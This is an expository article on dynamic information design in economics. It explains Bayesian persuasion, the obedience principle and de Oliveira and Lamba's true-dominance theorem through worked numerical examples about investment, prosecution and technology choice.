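# Dynamic Information Design: Which Sequences of Choices Disclosure Can Induce

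## Choosing while information arrives

Dynamic information design is the part of economic theory that studies how one party, the designer, can influence another, the agent, by choosing what the agent learns and when. The agent takes one action in each period and tries to maximize the expected payoff from the whole sequence. The designer does not offer money, give orders or change the payoff of any action, so she can influence the agent only through the agent's beliefs. The aim is to determine which sequences of actions she can induce and how often each can occur.

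### An investment that looks foolish afterwards

A small example from de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, already contains most of the difficulty. A chief executive can put money into a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. If she pays for both rounds, the project returns 4 in good market conditions and 0 in bad ones. If she pays for only one, it returns nothing. Her payoffs are:

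| | Not invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad state | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose an outsider learns only that the CEO invested and then pulled back. She may have made the first payment after good news and abandoned the project after bad news. Critics who overlook this possible change in her beliefs might call her incompetent. The middle column is worse than the left one in both rows, so staying out would have been better under any single belief about the market.

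Some numbers make this precise. The *state* is the unknown fact on which payoffs depend, here whether conditions are good or bad. The *prior* is the agent's probability for each state before she learns anything; take it to be one half. A *signal* is something she observes that may be more likely in one state than in another. Say the CEO reads a market study before the first round, and the study comes out strong with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. Bayes' rule turns her prior into a *posterior*, the belief she holds after the signal:

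P(good | strong) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The numerator is the probability that the state is good and the study is strong, and the denominator is the total probability of a strong study. By the same rule, a weak study lowers her belief to 0.2.

Suppose also that she learns the state between the two rounds. After a strong study, starting the project is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4, because she will continue in the good state and stop in the bad one, so she starts. After a weak study the same plan is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, and she stays out. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 the state is bad and the study is strong. She then invests, learns the state and stops, since a second payment would turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 2. She has made no mistake, because she never had to choose between the middle column and the left one. When she invested, the project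 could still end in either the middle column or the right one, and the chance of earning 2 made the risk worth taking.

An agent who follows Bayes' rule may change her belief a lot, but she cannot expect it to move in any particular direction. Before reading the study, the CEO holds a belief of 0.5. Her belief will move to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 half the time, so its average is still 0.5. Such a process is called a martingale, which means that the expected value of tomorrow's belief, given everything the agent knows today, is today's belief. If she expected to be more optimistic tomorrow, she would already have grounds to be more optimistic now. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know the chance of two heads. Her belief starts at 25%, and the first toss moves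 it to 50% or to zero with equal probability. A designer who makes the agent more optimistic in some cases must therefore make her more pessimistic in others, by enough to keep the average belief unchanged.

Real people keep to the budget only roughly. Augenblick and Rabin use the martingale property to derive a test. They measure uncertainty about an event with probability q as q(1 − q), and show that a Bayesian's squared changes of belief must on average add up to the fall in her uncertainty. For more than three thousand forecasters judging nearly 300 geopolitical events, the squared changes added up to about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to meeting the equality after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The Bayesian agent is therefore an idealisation, and probably a better one for some markets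 than for individuals.

### The order of play

The general model has the same structure as the example. A state ω is drawn from a prior p(ω). In each period the agent sees a signal and then acts, and the payoff comes after the last action. The payoff u(a, ω) can depend in any way on the state and the full action sequence a, so it can include sunk costs, deadlines and discounting.

A *sequential information structure*, written π, gives the probability π(s | ω) of each complete sequence of signals s in each state ω. In the CEO's case, the good state produces a strong study followed by good news with probability 0.8, and a weak study followed by good news with probability 0.2. The bad state produces a strong study followed by bad news with probability 0.2, and a weak study followed by bad news with probability 0.8. Since π covers whole sequences, signals can depend on earlier ones. For example,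 what the agent hears in the third period may depend on what she heard in the first.

A *strategy*, written σ, specifies what the agent does, possibly at random, after each sequence of signals. It must be *adapted*, meaning that the probabilities of her first t actions depend only on her first t signals. "Invest in the first round unless the news before the second round will be bad" is not adapted. This strategy would earn the CEO 1 on average, while her actual strategy earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.7. The critics are in effect blaming her for not following it, but she can't, because she chooses her first action before the second signal arrives.

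The agent's expected payoff is

U(σ, π, p) = Σ p(ω) Pr(a | ω) u(a, ω),

where the sum runs over all states and all action sequences, and Pr(a | ω) is the probability that σ, applied to the signals from π, produces the sequence a in state ω. An optimising agent uses an adapted strategy that no other adapted strategy beats.

### Persuasion in one period, and the promise of later news

With a single period, the designer faces the problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) solved in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with a probability of guilt of 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor is free to choose the investigation but must report its result honestly. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with complete evidence she convicts 30%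 of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It produces incriminating evidence with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and that evidence raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

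Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that signals can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. Here the judge's belief ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior of 0.3. In one period, a designer need only consider the distribution of posteriors, because the belief at the moment of choice determines the action.

Over several periods, a person's best choice depends on the information still to come as well as on her current belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) make this point in *Attention Capture*, which studies someone who decides at each moment whether to keep watching or to stop and act. The CEO's problem shows how much future information can matter. Suppose her prior on the good state is now 0.4, she has no market study, and a contractor who profits from the first round controls what she learns. Without any disclosure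 she stays out, since investing twice is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4. If the contractor can disclose something only before the first round, he is in the prosecutor's position. She starts when her belief reaches 0.5, and he can raise it that far with probability at most 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If he instead says nothing at first and promises to reveal the state after the first round, she can stop after one round if the state is bad. Starting is then worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, so she always starts.

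At a belief q near these values, starting is worth 3q − 1 with the promise and 4q − 2 without it. When q lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the promise alone is therefore enough to make her start when she would otherwise refuse. With the promise, she also invests and then pulls back with probability 0.6. De Oliveira and Lamba find that the highest probability any disclosure policy can achieve is two-thirds.

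According to *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), the new element in dynamic settings is that information can serve as a reward for behaviour over time. This also makes the design problem hard. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) notes that the incentive to wait today depends on what the designer has promised for tomorrow, which depends on the promise for the day after, so the designer cannot solve the problem one period at a time.

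The reward can take different forms. In *Moving the goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020), a worker faces a task of unknown difficulty. An early disclosure makes him optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, he learns this only after he has done enough work to put the hard task within reach, and he then finishes a task he would never have taken on at the outset. In *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023), the state keeps changing, so the sender can influence even a receiver who knows the current state by threatening to conceal later changes. A designer may not gain by spreading disclosure out, but *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) identifies two separate conditions that guarantee a strict gain, one of which is that the designer is less patient than the agent.

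### What the baseline model assumes

The designer and anyone analysing the agent's behaviour know the agent's payoffs. This assumption is weaker than it seems, because the state can include facts about the agent's own tastes that she learns over time. The state stays fixed throughout, so the baseline excludes Ball's model, in which the state changes. There are finitely many periods, actions and states. This is mostly a convenience, but it is useful because it turns the search for feasible behaviour into a problem with finitely many linear inequalities.

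Commitment is a stronger assumption. The designer announces her rule for sending signals at the start and cannot change it. Suppose the contractor would like the second payment as well as the first. Once the CEO has made the first, he does better to stay silent, because at a belief of 0.4 she would rather continue, with an expected payoff of −0.4, than pull back and take −1. A CEO who foresaw the silence would stay out from the beginning, so the contractor's promise to inform her is useless unless it binds him. Bergemann and Morris concede that commitment may be problematic in many settings and defend it as a benchmark. Some problems don't require it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a designer who wants only to hold the agent's attention can release information so that she always prefers to deliver the rest, partly because information cannot be taken back once given. The designer also does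 not have to know the state. Bergemann and Morris observe that a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has.

Finally, signals do not depend on the agent's actions. The CEO would learn the state on schedule even if she had stayed out, though by then she could not use the news. For the same reason, the assumption makes no difference in Koh and Sanguanmoo's attention problem, where the only history that still matters at any date is the one in which the agent has kept waiting. It can limit the designer in other problems, because a designer who could withhold news from a disobedient agent would have another way to apply pressure.

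### Bringing behaviour about and explaining it

Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal and a metaphorical reading of information design. In the literal reading, a designer wants to know what behaviour they can bring about. In the metaphorical reading, an observer sees someone's choices but not their information, and wants to know what could explain the choices. There is no actual designer in this case, but the observer imagines one to find out what behaviour is possible under any information at all.

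The designer and the observer both look for a triple (σ, π, p) that generates the behaviour, where the strategy σ is optimal for an agent with prior p who receives signals from π. Such a triple gives the designer a plan and the observer an explanation. If none exists, the designer cannot produce the behaviour, and the observer can reject the hypothesis that a Bayesian with those payoffs made those choices. Behaviour generated by such a triple *can be rationalized*, in the observer's language, or *can be induced*, in the designer's. The designer's preferences do not affect which behaviours are feasible, only which one she picks from the feasible set.

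An observer usually does not know the prior and may try any that helps, while a designer normally has to take it as given. This difference affects how often a sequence can occur, but not whether it can occur at all, as long as the prior gives every state some probability. A first signal can then move the prior to any other belief with positive probability.

How much has to match depends on the target. With the market study and the prior of one half, the CEO's behaviour has these probabilities:

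| | Not invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bad state | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the target is one action sequence, any positive probability is enough, so the 0.1 in the bottom row suffices for investing and pulling back. If the target is a distribution over sequences, the triple has to reproduce the whole bottom row. If the target is a joint distribution over sequences and states, the triple has to reproduce all six cells above that row.

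Information can make the CEO invest and then pull back some of the time, but not with probability one, because if she were certain to pull back she would stay out instead. This difference disappears in a one-period problem, where, as de Oliveira and Lamba show, any action an optimising agent takes with positive probability is one she would take for certain under some other prior and information. The table's cells must also satisfy restrictions that do not show up in the totals. If the bottom row stayed the same but the CEO invested twice only in the bad state, she could infer that conditions were bad whenever she was about to make the second payment, and she would save 1 by pulling back.

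The assumption that the agent is Bayesian matters less for which sequences of choices can occur than for how often they occur. De Oliveira and Lamba remark that people whose beliefs break the martingale rule could follow exactly the same set of sequences as Bayesians, provided their beliefs rule out the same states. But the frequencies could differ. For example, a CEO who was always confident before the first round and always despondent before the second would invest and pull back every time.

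## Replacing signals with recommendations

An observer can show that some behaviour is possible by finding one triple (σ, π, p) that generates it. Showing that it is impossible looks much harder because it requires ruling out every such triple, and an information structure can contain any number of signals, with later signals depending on earlier ones in any way. The search becomes manageable because many signals differ only in ways that don't affect what the agent does.

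Suppose the CEO's market study now has three possible grades, with these probabilities:

| | Excellent | Fair | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bad state | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

As before, her prior is one half and she learns the state between the two rounds. An excellent study raises her belief in the good state to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. A fair one raises it to 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67, and a weak one lowers it to 0.2. Starting is worth 3q − 1 at belief q, so she starts after an excellent or a fair study and stays out after a weak one.

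An assistant now reads everything for her and passes on only a suggested action. Before the first round, he says "invest" if the study is excellent or fair and "stay out" if it is weak. If she has invested, he later says "continue" in the good state and "pull back" in the bad one. She hears "invest" with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one, so hearing it raises her belief that the state is good to 0.8, and she is willing to invest. In each state, she takes the same actions with the same probabilities as when she read the study herself.

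### The obedience principle

This replacement always works, a result De Oliveira and Lamba call the *obedience principle*. If some information structure can induce a behaviour, so can one that recommends an action in each period and makes obeying an optimal plan for the agent.

The proof starts from a triple (σ, π, p) in which σ is optimal, and composes the strategy with the information structure:

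(σ ∘ π)(a | ω) = Σ σ(a | s) π(s | ω),

where the sum runs over all signal sequences s. Each term is the probability that s occurs in state ω, multiplied by the probability that the agent then takes the actions a. The total is the probability of a in state ω.

The designer can therefore use σ ∘ π as an information structure whose signals are actions. In each period, the assistant observes the original signals so far, selects the action σ prescribes, randomising if σ requires it, and tells the agent only that action. He never needs to know future signals, because σ is adapted.

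If the agent obeys, every action sequence has the same probability in every state as before. Writing Id for the strategy of always obeying, her payoff is

U(Id, σ ∘ π, p) = U(σ, π, p).

It remains to show that she has no reason to disobey. Suppose some other way of responding to the recommendations, D, gave her more. With the original signals, she could have done the assistant's job herself: work out what σ would choose, then change it as D prescribes. This combined strategy, D ∘ σ, is adapted because σ and D both are, and it produces exactly what disobedience produces:

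U(D ∘ σ, π, p) = U(D, σ ∘ π, p) > U(Id, σ ∘ π, p) = U(σ, π, p).

So D ∘ σ would have beaten σ from the start, which contradicts the assumption that σ was optimal.

The argument works because the agent could have worked out everything the assistant tells her from the signals. With the signals, she can imitate any response to his recommendations, but with only the recommendations she cannot imitate every response to the signals. After a weak study, for example, the CEO could have started anyway and waited for the news, at an expected loss of 0.4. After the assistant's "stay out" she has the same belief, but no further news will come, so she would lose at least 1 by starting.

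The assistant must also give his recommendations one at a time. If he told the CEO at the outset to "invest, then pull back", she would ignore him and stay out.

### What the replacement keeps and loses

The joint distribution of action sequences and states stays the same, as does the agent's expected payoff. The designer's expected payoff also stays the same if she cares only about actions and the state.

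Replacing signals with recommendations does not preserve the path of beliefs. With the three-grade study, the CEO's belief when she invests is either 0.91 or 0.67, while with the assistant it is always 0.8. If she reads the study herself and stays out, she still learns the state later, whereas with the assistant her belief stays at 0.2. The squared changes in belief that Augenblick and Rabin measure add up to 0.25 on average with the study and 0.17 with the assistant, although her choices are the same. An observer who sees only choices and states therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, and a designer who wants to keep the agent in suspense cannot use recommendations alone.

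The principle can fail if the agent's own payoff depends on her beliefs. Suppose a patient will enjoy a holiday only if she knows for certain whether she is ill, whatever the answer. A doctor can always get her to go by telling her the test result. If he instead says "go" in both cases, she learns nothing and stays at home. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, study one-period problems in which the agent's choice depends only on her belief and her own type. They show that recommendations suffice if and only if any course of action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief in between. An agent who maximises expected payoff always meets this condition, because her payoff from each action is linear in her belief. This is why the assistant could merge "excellent" and "fair" without changing what the CEO wanted to do.

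Bergemann and Morris list further assumptions behind the principle, including that every information structure is feasible and that using information costs nothing. The feasibility assumption fails if, say, the law requires the designer to publish the full study, because she can then no longer put an assistant between the study and the CEO.

### Where the principle comes from

Economists first proved results of this kind for games in which several players communicate through a mediator. The players report their private information, and the mediator replies with recommended actions. Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, showed that in games with many stages this simple form of communication can produce any outcome that a more elaborate form can. She used Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own plan. Myerson (1986) worked out which outcomes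 a mediator can produce when players must also respond sensibly to events they did not expect.

In those models the mediator learns about the world from the players. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, instead characterised the possible outcomes of a one-period game when players may receive any additional signals, including signals about a state that none of them knows. These are again the outcomes that can arise when a mediator recommends actions that the players are willing to follow. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, extended this result to many stages and to mediators who also observe past actions.

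With several players, whether the principle holds depends on how strictly equilibrium is defined. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that it can fail for sequential equilibrium, which requires every player to act optimally even after events that should not occur in equilibrium. To deter one player from deviating, the mediator may need another player to hold an unusual belief about what went wrong, and sometimes only messages other than recommendations can support that belief. They also prove that the principle holds for sequential equilibrium when there is only one agent.

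In the single-agent problem, it is therefore enough to compare whole plans at the start. If the CEO could gain by disobeying after some recommendation she might receive, she could include that change in her initial plan and raise her expected payoff.

### Deviation rules

The proof used D for a way of responding to recommendations, called a *deviation rule*. It is an adapted map from A, the set of action sequences, to Δ(A), the set of lotteries over action sequences. D(b | a) is the probability that the agent takes the sequence b when the recommended sequence is a.

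*Adapted* has the same meaning here as it did for strategies: the probabilities of the first t actions taken depend only on the first t actions recommended. Let a and a′ be two sequences with the same first t actions. Then, for every possible list of actions b₁, …, bₜ,

Σ D(b | a) = Σ D(b | a′),

where both sums run over all sequences b that begin with b₁, …, bₜ. The left side is the probability of beginning with those actions when the recommendations will turn out to be a, and the right side is the same probability for a′. They must be equal because, after t recommendations, the agent cannot tell which of the two sequences she is in.

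A strategy is an adapted map from signal sequences to lotteries over action sequences. If the signals are recommendations, the set of signal sequences is A, so a strategy is exactly a deviation rule. Obedience is therefore optimal if and only if no deviation rule gives a higher payoff than Id.

An observer can also read a deviation rule D as advice of the form "whenever you were going to do this, do that instead". The observer can give this advice without knowing anything about the agent's signals, and the agent can follow it whatever she has learned, by applying D to what she intended to do.

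In the investment example there are three action sequences, so an adviser who names one replacement for each has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible maps. Adaptedness requires the replacements for "invest, then pull back" and "invest twice" to have the same first action, because both sequences begin with investing. The adviser can either replace both with "not invest", which he can do in one way, or replace each with a sequence that begins with investing, which he can do in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. He can replace "not invest" with any of the three sequences, because no other sequence begins in the same way. There are therefore 3 × (1 + 4) = 15 adapted maps.

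The critics' advice, "do not invest whenever you would later pull back", is one of the twelve others. It replaces "invest, then pull back" with "not invest" and leaves "invest twice" unchanged. The probability of investing in the first round would then be 0 if the second recommendation is "pull back" and 1 if it is "continue", but the equation above requires these two probabilities to be equal. To be sure of avoiding the wasted first payment, she would have to give up the successful projects as well.

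Under an adapted rule, later changes can still depend on later recommendations. De Oliveira and Lamba use a problem in which the agent chooses left or right twice. One of their rules replaces "left, left" with "right, right", and "left, right" with "right, left". Both replacements change the first move to right. They differ only in the second move, which the agent makes after hearing the second recommendation.

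Adaptedness excludes a larger share of maps as the number of periods grows. With three periods and two actions in each, there are eight sequences. About 16.8 million (8⁸) maps assign a single replacement to each sequence, and only 16,384 of them are adapted.

### The gain from deviating

Let γ(a, ω) be the joint probability that the recommended sequence is a and the state is ω. It equals p(ω) π(a | ω), where π is now the information structure that makes the recommendations. The six cells in the earlier table of the CEO's behaviour are an example of γ. Each row total is the prior probability of that state, so dividing a cell by its row total gives the probability of that recommendation in that state. In the good state, for instance, the assistant recommends investing twice with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

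An agent who follows D instead of obeying gains, on average,

G(D, γ) = Σ γ(a, ω) D(b | a) [u(b, ω) − u(a, ω)],

where the sum runs over all recommended sequences a, all replacements b and all states ω. The bracket is the change in payoff from taking b instead of a, and the two factors before it give the probability of that change. Obedience is optimal exactly when G(D, γ) ≤ 0 for every deviation rule D.

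For the CEO, the gain is the sum of one part from changing "not invest" and another from changing the two sequences that begin with investing. Leaving "not invest" alone contributes 0. Replacing it with "invest, then pull back" contributes −0.5, and replacing it with "invest twice" contributes 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.6. The five adapted ways to treat the other two sequences contribute:

| "Invest, then pull back" becomes | "Invest twice" becomes | Contribution to the gain |
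|---|---|---|
| Invest, then pull back | Invest twice | 0 |
| Invest twice | Invest twice | −0.1 |
| Not invest | Not invest | −0.7 |
| Invest, then pull back | Invest, then pull back | −1.2 |
| Invest twice | Invest, then pull back | −1.3 |

In the third row, for example, she saves 1 in the bad state with probability 0.1 and loses 2 in the good state with probability 0.4, so the contribution is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. None of the fifteen sums is positive, so she does best to obey. Following the critics' advice would gain her 0.1, so obeying would no longer be best if rules that are not adapted were allowed.

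The earlier variant of the table, in which she invests twice only in the bad state, fails this test because she would gain 0.4 × (−1 + 2) = 0.4 by following the rule "always pull back".

The formula contains no posterior beliefs, although the agent uses them when she decides. After hearing "invest", the CEO compares the 1.4 she expects from starting with the 0 she would get by staying out. Bergemann and Morris point out that multiplying both sides of such a comparison by the probability of the recommendation does not change which is larger. Here that probability is 0.5, so the 1.4 becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.7, the number in the third row with its sign reversed. The multiplication cancels the division in Bayes' rule, so the only probabilities left are those in γ.

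This makes the gain linear in γ when D is fixed, and in D when γ is fixed. Because the gain is linear in D, a rule that chooses at random between two others gains the weighted average of their gains. Every random deviation rule in the CEO's problem is equivalent to a lottery over the fifteen, so it cannot have a positive gain if none of them does. Random rules matter only in the dominance tests, where one rule has to work in every state.

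Linearity in γ means that if obedience is optimal under two joint distributions, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them. A designer can therefore toss a coin in private to choose between two obedient schemes. The agent would obey even if she knew the result, so she has no reason to disobey when she doesn't know it.

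## Which single sequences can be induced

The obedience test checks one joint distribution γ of action sequences and states at a time. A designer can induce a particular sequence if some γ that gives it positive probability passes the test. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that if every such γ fails, a single deviation rule is enough to show that all of them fail. Their theorem extends an older result about a single choice.

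### One period: the Wald-Pearce lemma

Three actions in an example from Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, work like two bets and a safe option:

| | Bet on state 1 | Bet on state 2 | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The safe option is never the agent's best choice, even though neither bet is better than it in both states. If she gives state 1 probability q, the bet on state 1 is worth 1 + 3q, which is at least 2.5 when q is one half or more. The bet on state 2 is worth 4 − 3q, which is at least 2.5 when q is one half or less. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, she expects 2.5 in either state, which is more than the safe option is worth at any belief.

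By the *Wald-Pearce lemma*, this always happens. In a finite one-period problem, an action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some *mixed action*, meaning a lottery over actions, gives a strictly higher payoff in every state. Abraham Wald found a closely related result in statistics in the 1940s, but game theorists usually cite Pearce (1984), *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*.

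One direction is immediate. If a lottery pays more than an action in every state, it also pays more on average at any belief, so at least one action in the lottery must be better at that belief. For the other direction, let a be the action in question, α a mixed action and q a belief, and write the gain from switching as

g(α, q) = E_q[u(α, ω) − u(a, ω)].

We can treat this as a game in which a critic picks α to make this gain large and an opponent picks the belief q to make it small. If the critic moves second, he can respond to q, and the gain is min_q max_α g(α, q). It is positive exactly when a is never a best response, because for each belief the critic can then find an α that does better than a. If the critic moves first, the gain is max_α min_q g(α, q). Since g is linear in q, the opponent can minimize it by choosing a belief that is certain of one state. The gain is therefore positive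 exactly when some α beats a in every state.

Moving second cannot hurt the critic. By von Neumann's min-max theorem it does not help him either, as long as he can randomise:

min_q max_α g(α, q) = max_α min_q g(α, q).

If one side is positive, so is the other, which proves the lemma. By the theorem, if there is a better alternative for every belief, then there is a single alternative that is better at every belief. For the safe option, both sides equal 0.5, with the opponent picking a belief of one half and the critic picking the fair coin.

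### Apparent dominance

With several periods, one could treat each sequence of choices as a single action and apply the lemma again. A sequence a is *apparently dominated* if some lottery α over sequences satisfies u(α, ω) > u(a, ω) in every state ω.

A designer can induce any sequence that is not apparently dominated. By the lemma, for each such sequence there is a belief at which no other sequence is better. An agent who starts with that belief and learns nothing more is willing to follow the whole sequence with probability one.

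The investment example shows that apparent dominance is not sufficient to rule out a sequence. Staying out apparently dominates "invest, then pull back", yet the CEO with the market study sometimes followed that sequence. She started investing for the payoff from investing twice, which apparent dominance does not take into account.

### True dominance

De Oliveira and Lamba therefore judge a deviation rule by its effect on every sequence the agent might have intended. A rule D dominates the sequence a if

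u(D(a), ω) > u(a, ω) for every state ω, and

u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every sequence b and every state ω,

where u(D(b), ω) is the expected payoff from the lottery that D puts in place of b. In words, D strictly improves a in every state and harms no sequence in any state. If such a rule exists, a is *truly dominated*. Time enters the definition only through the requirement that D be adapted. With one period that requirement has no effect, so a critic can replace a and leave every other action alone, and true dominance is the same as the strict dominance in the Wald-Pearce lemma.

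Their Theorem 1 is that a sequence cannot be rationalized exactly when it is truly dominated.

In the investment problem, a rule that dominates "invest, then pull back" cannot lower the payoff from "invest twice." Investing twice pays 2 in the good state, more than any other sequence does, so the rule must leave that sequence unchanged. Because the rule is adapted, it must also keep the first investment when the CEO was going to pull back. It can only make her continue some of the time, which lowers her payoff in the bad state. So no rule, random or not, dominates "invest, then pull back."

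The answer would be different if the project returned only 2 in the good state instead of 4. Investing twice would then pay 0 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. Following the rule "never invest" would leave the CEO no worse off whatever sequence she had planned, and would save her 1 whenever she was going to invest and then pull back, so "invest, then pull back" would be truly dominated. With any return above 2, good enough news would make her invest at first, and bad news could then make her pull back.

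### Why a truly dominated sequence cannot occur

Suppose D dominates a, and take any triple (σ, π, p) under which the agent follows a with positive probability. Let γ be the joint distribution of sequences and states that the triple generates. Instead of σ, the agent could use the adapted strategy D ∘ σ, which changes her expected payoff by

U(D ∘ σ, π, p) − U(σ, π, p) = Σ γ(b, ω) [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)],

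where the sum runs over all sequences b and all states ω. No term is negative, because D harms no sequence in any state. Since a has positive probability, γ(a, ω) is positive in at least one state, and the bracket for a is strictly positive in every state. The whole sum is therefore positive, so σ was not optimal. This holds for every triple that gives a positive probability, and so no triple rationalizes a.

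### Waiting to choose a technology

De Oliveira and Lamba's second example shows how such a rule can settle a less obvious case. A firm can bet on technology x or technology y. It earns 5 if its bet matches the state, X or Y, and 3 if it does not. It can also wait one period before betting, written w, but waiting multiplies its payoff by δ, which lies between 0 and 1:

| | x | y | wx | wy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
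| State X | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| State Y | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

Both waiting sequences are apparently dominated, because making the same bet a period earlier always pays more. But the rule "bet now on whatever you would choose later" is not adapted, since the firm may be waiting to find out which bet to make.

If δ is below 3/5, the rule "bet on x instead of waiting" is good enough. It guarantees 3, while waiting pays at most 5δ. When δ is above 3/5, this rule harms a firm that would have waited and then correctly chosen y. A better rule replaces both wx and wy with an even lottery over x and y, and leaves x and y unchanged. The lottery pays 4 on average in either state, which is more than 5δ whenever δ is below 4/5. The rule is adapted because it treats wx and wy alike. (De Oliveira and Lamba print it with x replaced by y. This must be a slip, because the change would cost the firm 2 whenever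 x was the right bet.)

A designer can induce the firm to wait exactly when δ ≥ 4/5. Suppose the firm's prior is one half, it learns nothing before the first period, and it learns the state before the second. Betting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5δ, so waiting is optimal when δ ≥ 4/5. The firm then follows wx in state X and wy in state Y. The threshold depends on the firm's attitude to risk, because a more risk-averse firm would gain less from the lottery.

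An option the firm does not take can also change the threshold. In an early draft, de Oliveira and Lamba add a riskier project, which pays 6 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. A firm that waits must now decide in the first period which project to keep open. If it expects to learn the state, it will keep the riskier one, because 6δ is more than 5δ. Full disclosure therefore no longer induces the firm to wait and keep the original project open.

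A less accurate signal can induce the firm to keep the original project and then wait. Suppose the prior is one half and the firm will see a signal that is correct with probability 3/4. Following the signal is worth (3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 3)δ = 4.5δ with the original project and 3/4 × 6δ = 4.5δ with the riskier one, so the firm is willing to keep the original. It is also willing to wait if 4.5δ is at least 4, or δ ≥ 8/9.

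If δ is below 8/9, no information can induce this sequence. For example, let δ = 0.85 and suppose a firm that was going to wait with the original project changes its plan. With probability 0.7 it bets at once, choosing x or y by a fair coin toss, and with probability 0.3 it waits with the riskier project and makes the corresponding bet later. It gains 0.08 if its original bet would have been correct and 0.25 if it would have been wrong. Neither change alone would gain in both cases, because betting at once loses 0.25 if the original bet would have been correct, and switching projects loses 2.55 if it would have been wrong.

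### From many rules to one

The harder half of the theorem is that a dominating rule exists whenever a sequence cannot be rationalized. By the obedience principle, it is enough to consider recommendations, so the starting point is this statement:

for every γ with γ(a) > 0, there is a deviation rule D with G(D, γ) > 0,

where γ(a) is the total probability of the sequence a. The aim is to reverse the order:

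there is a deviation rule D with G(D, γ) > 0 for every γ with γ(a) > 0.

A rule that satisfies the reversed statement dominates a. It improves a in every state, as putting all the probability on a in that state shows. It also does not harm any other sequence b in any state. If it did, putting probability 1 − ε on b in that state and ε on a would make the rule's average gain negative for small enough ε.

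The Wald-Pearce lemma used the min-max theorem to exchange "for every" and "there is". The same exchange is needed here, but the value of the game in which the critic chooses D and his opponent chooses γ does not settle whether a can be rationalized. Writing the problem in terms of γ removes one difficulty, because the gain is linear in γ, whereas the expected payoff is not linear in the prior and the information structure together. The remaining difficulty is that the opponent's set of choices does not contain all its limits. It includes distributions in which a has probability 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but not their limit, in which a has probability zero. The opponent can put nearly all the probability on behaviour that no rule improves, which brings the critic's best gain as close to zero as desired. As the draft notes, the value of the game is then zero whether or not a can be rationalized.

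Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, show that the usual geometric argument still gives a result when the set of situations is missing part of its boundary: if an action is never optimal, some mixed action is at least as good in every situation and strictly better in at least one. This result is too weak for Theorem 1, because the rule might improve some other sequence and leave the sequence *a* unchanged.

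Requiring a to have probability at least ε would restore the missing edge, and the min-max theorem would then give a rule for each ε. But the rule might slightly harm other sequences, and the improvement to a outweighs that harm only when a is likely enough. As ε shrinks, the permitted harm shrinks too, and the improvement to a might also shrink to zero.

Whether this can happen depends on how the least possible harm grows with the improvement. Let m be the probability of a, and suppose a rule that improves a by r does harm h elsewhere, so its gain is mr − h. If the least possible harm were r², the rule with r = m/2 would gain m²/4, so there would be a profitable rule for every m. But no single rule would be profitable for every m, because any rule with r > 0 has a negative gain when m is below r. Suppose instead that the least harm is kr for some constant k. If k were positive, no rule would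 be profitable once m fell below k. So if there is a profitable rule for every m, k must be zero, and some rule improves a without doing any harm.

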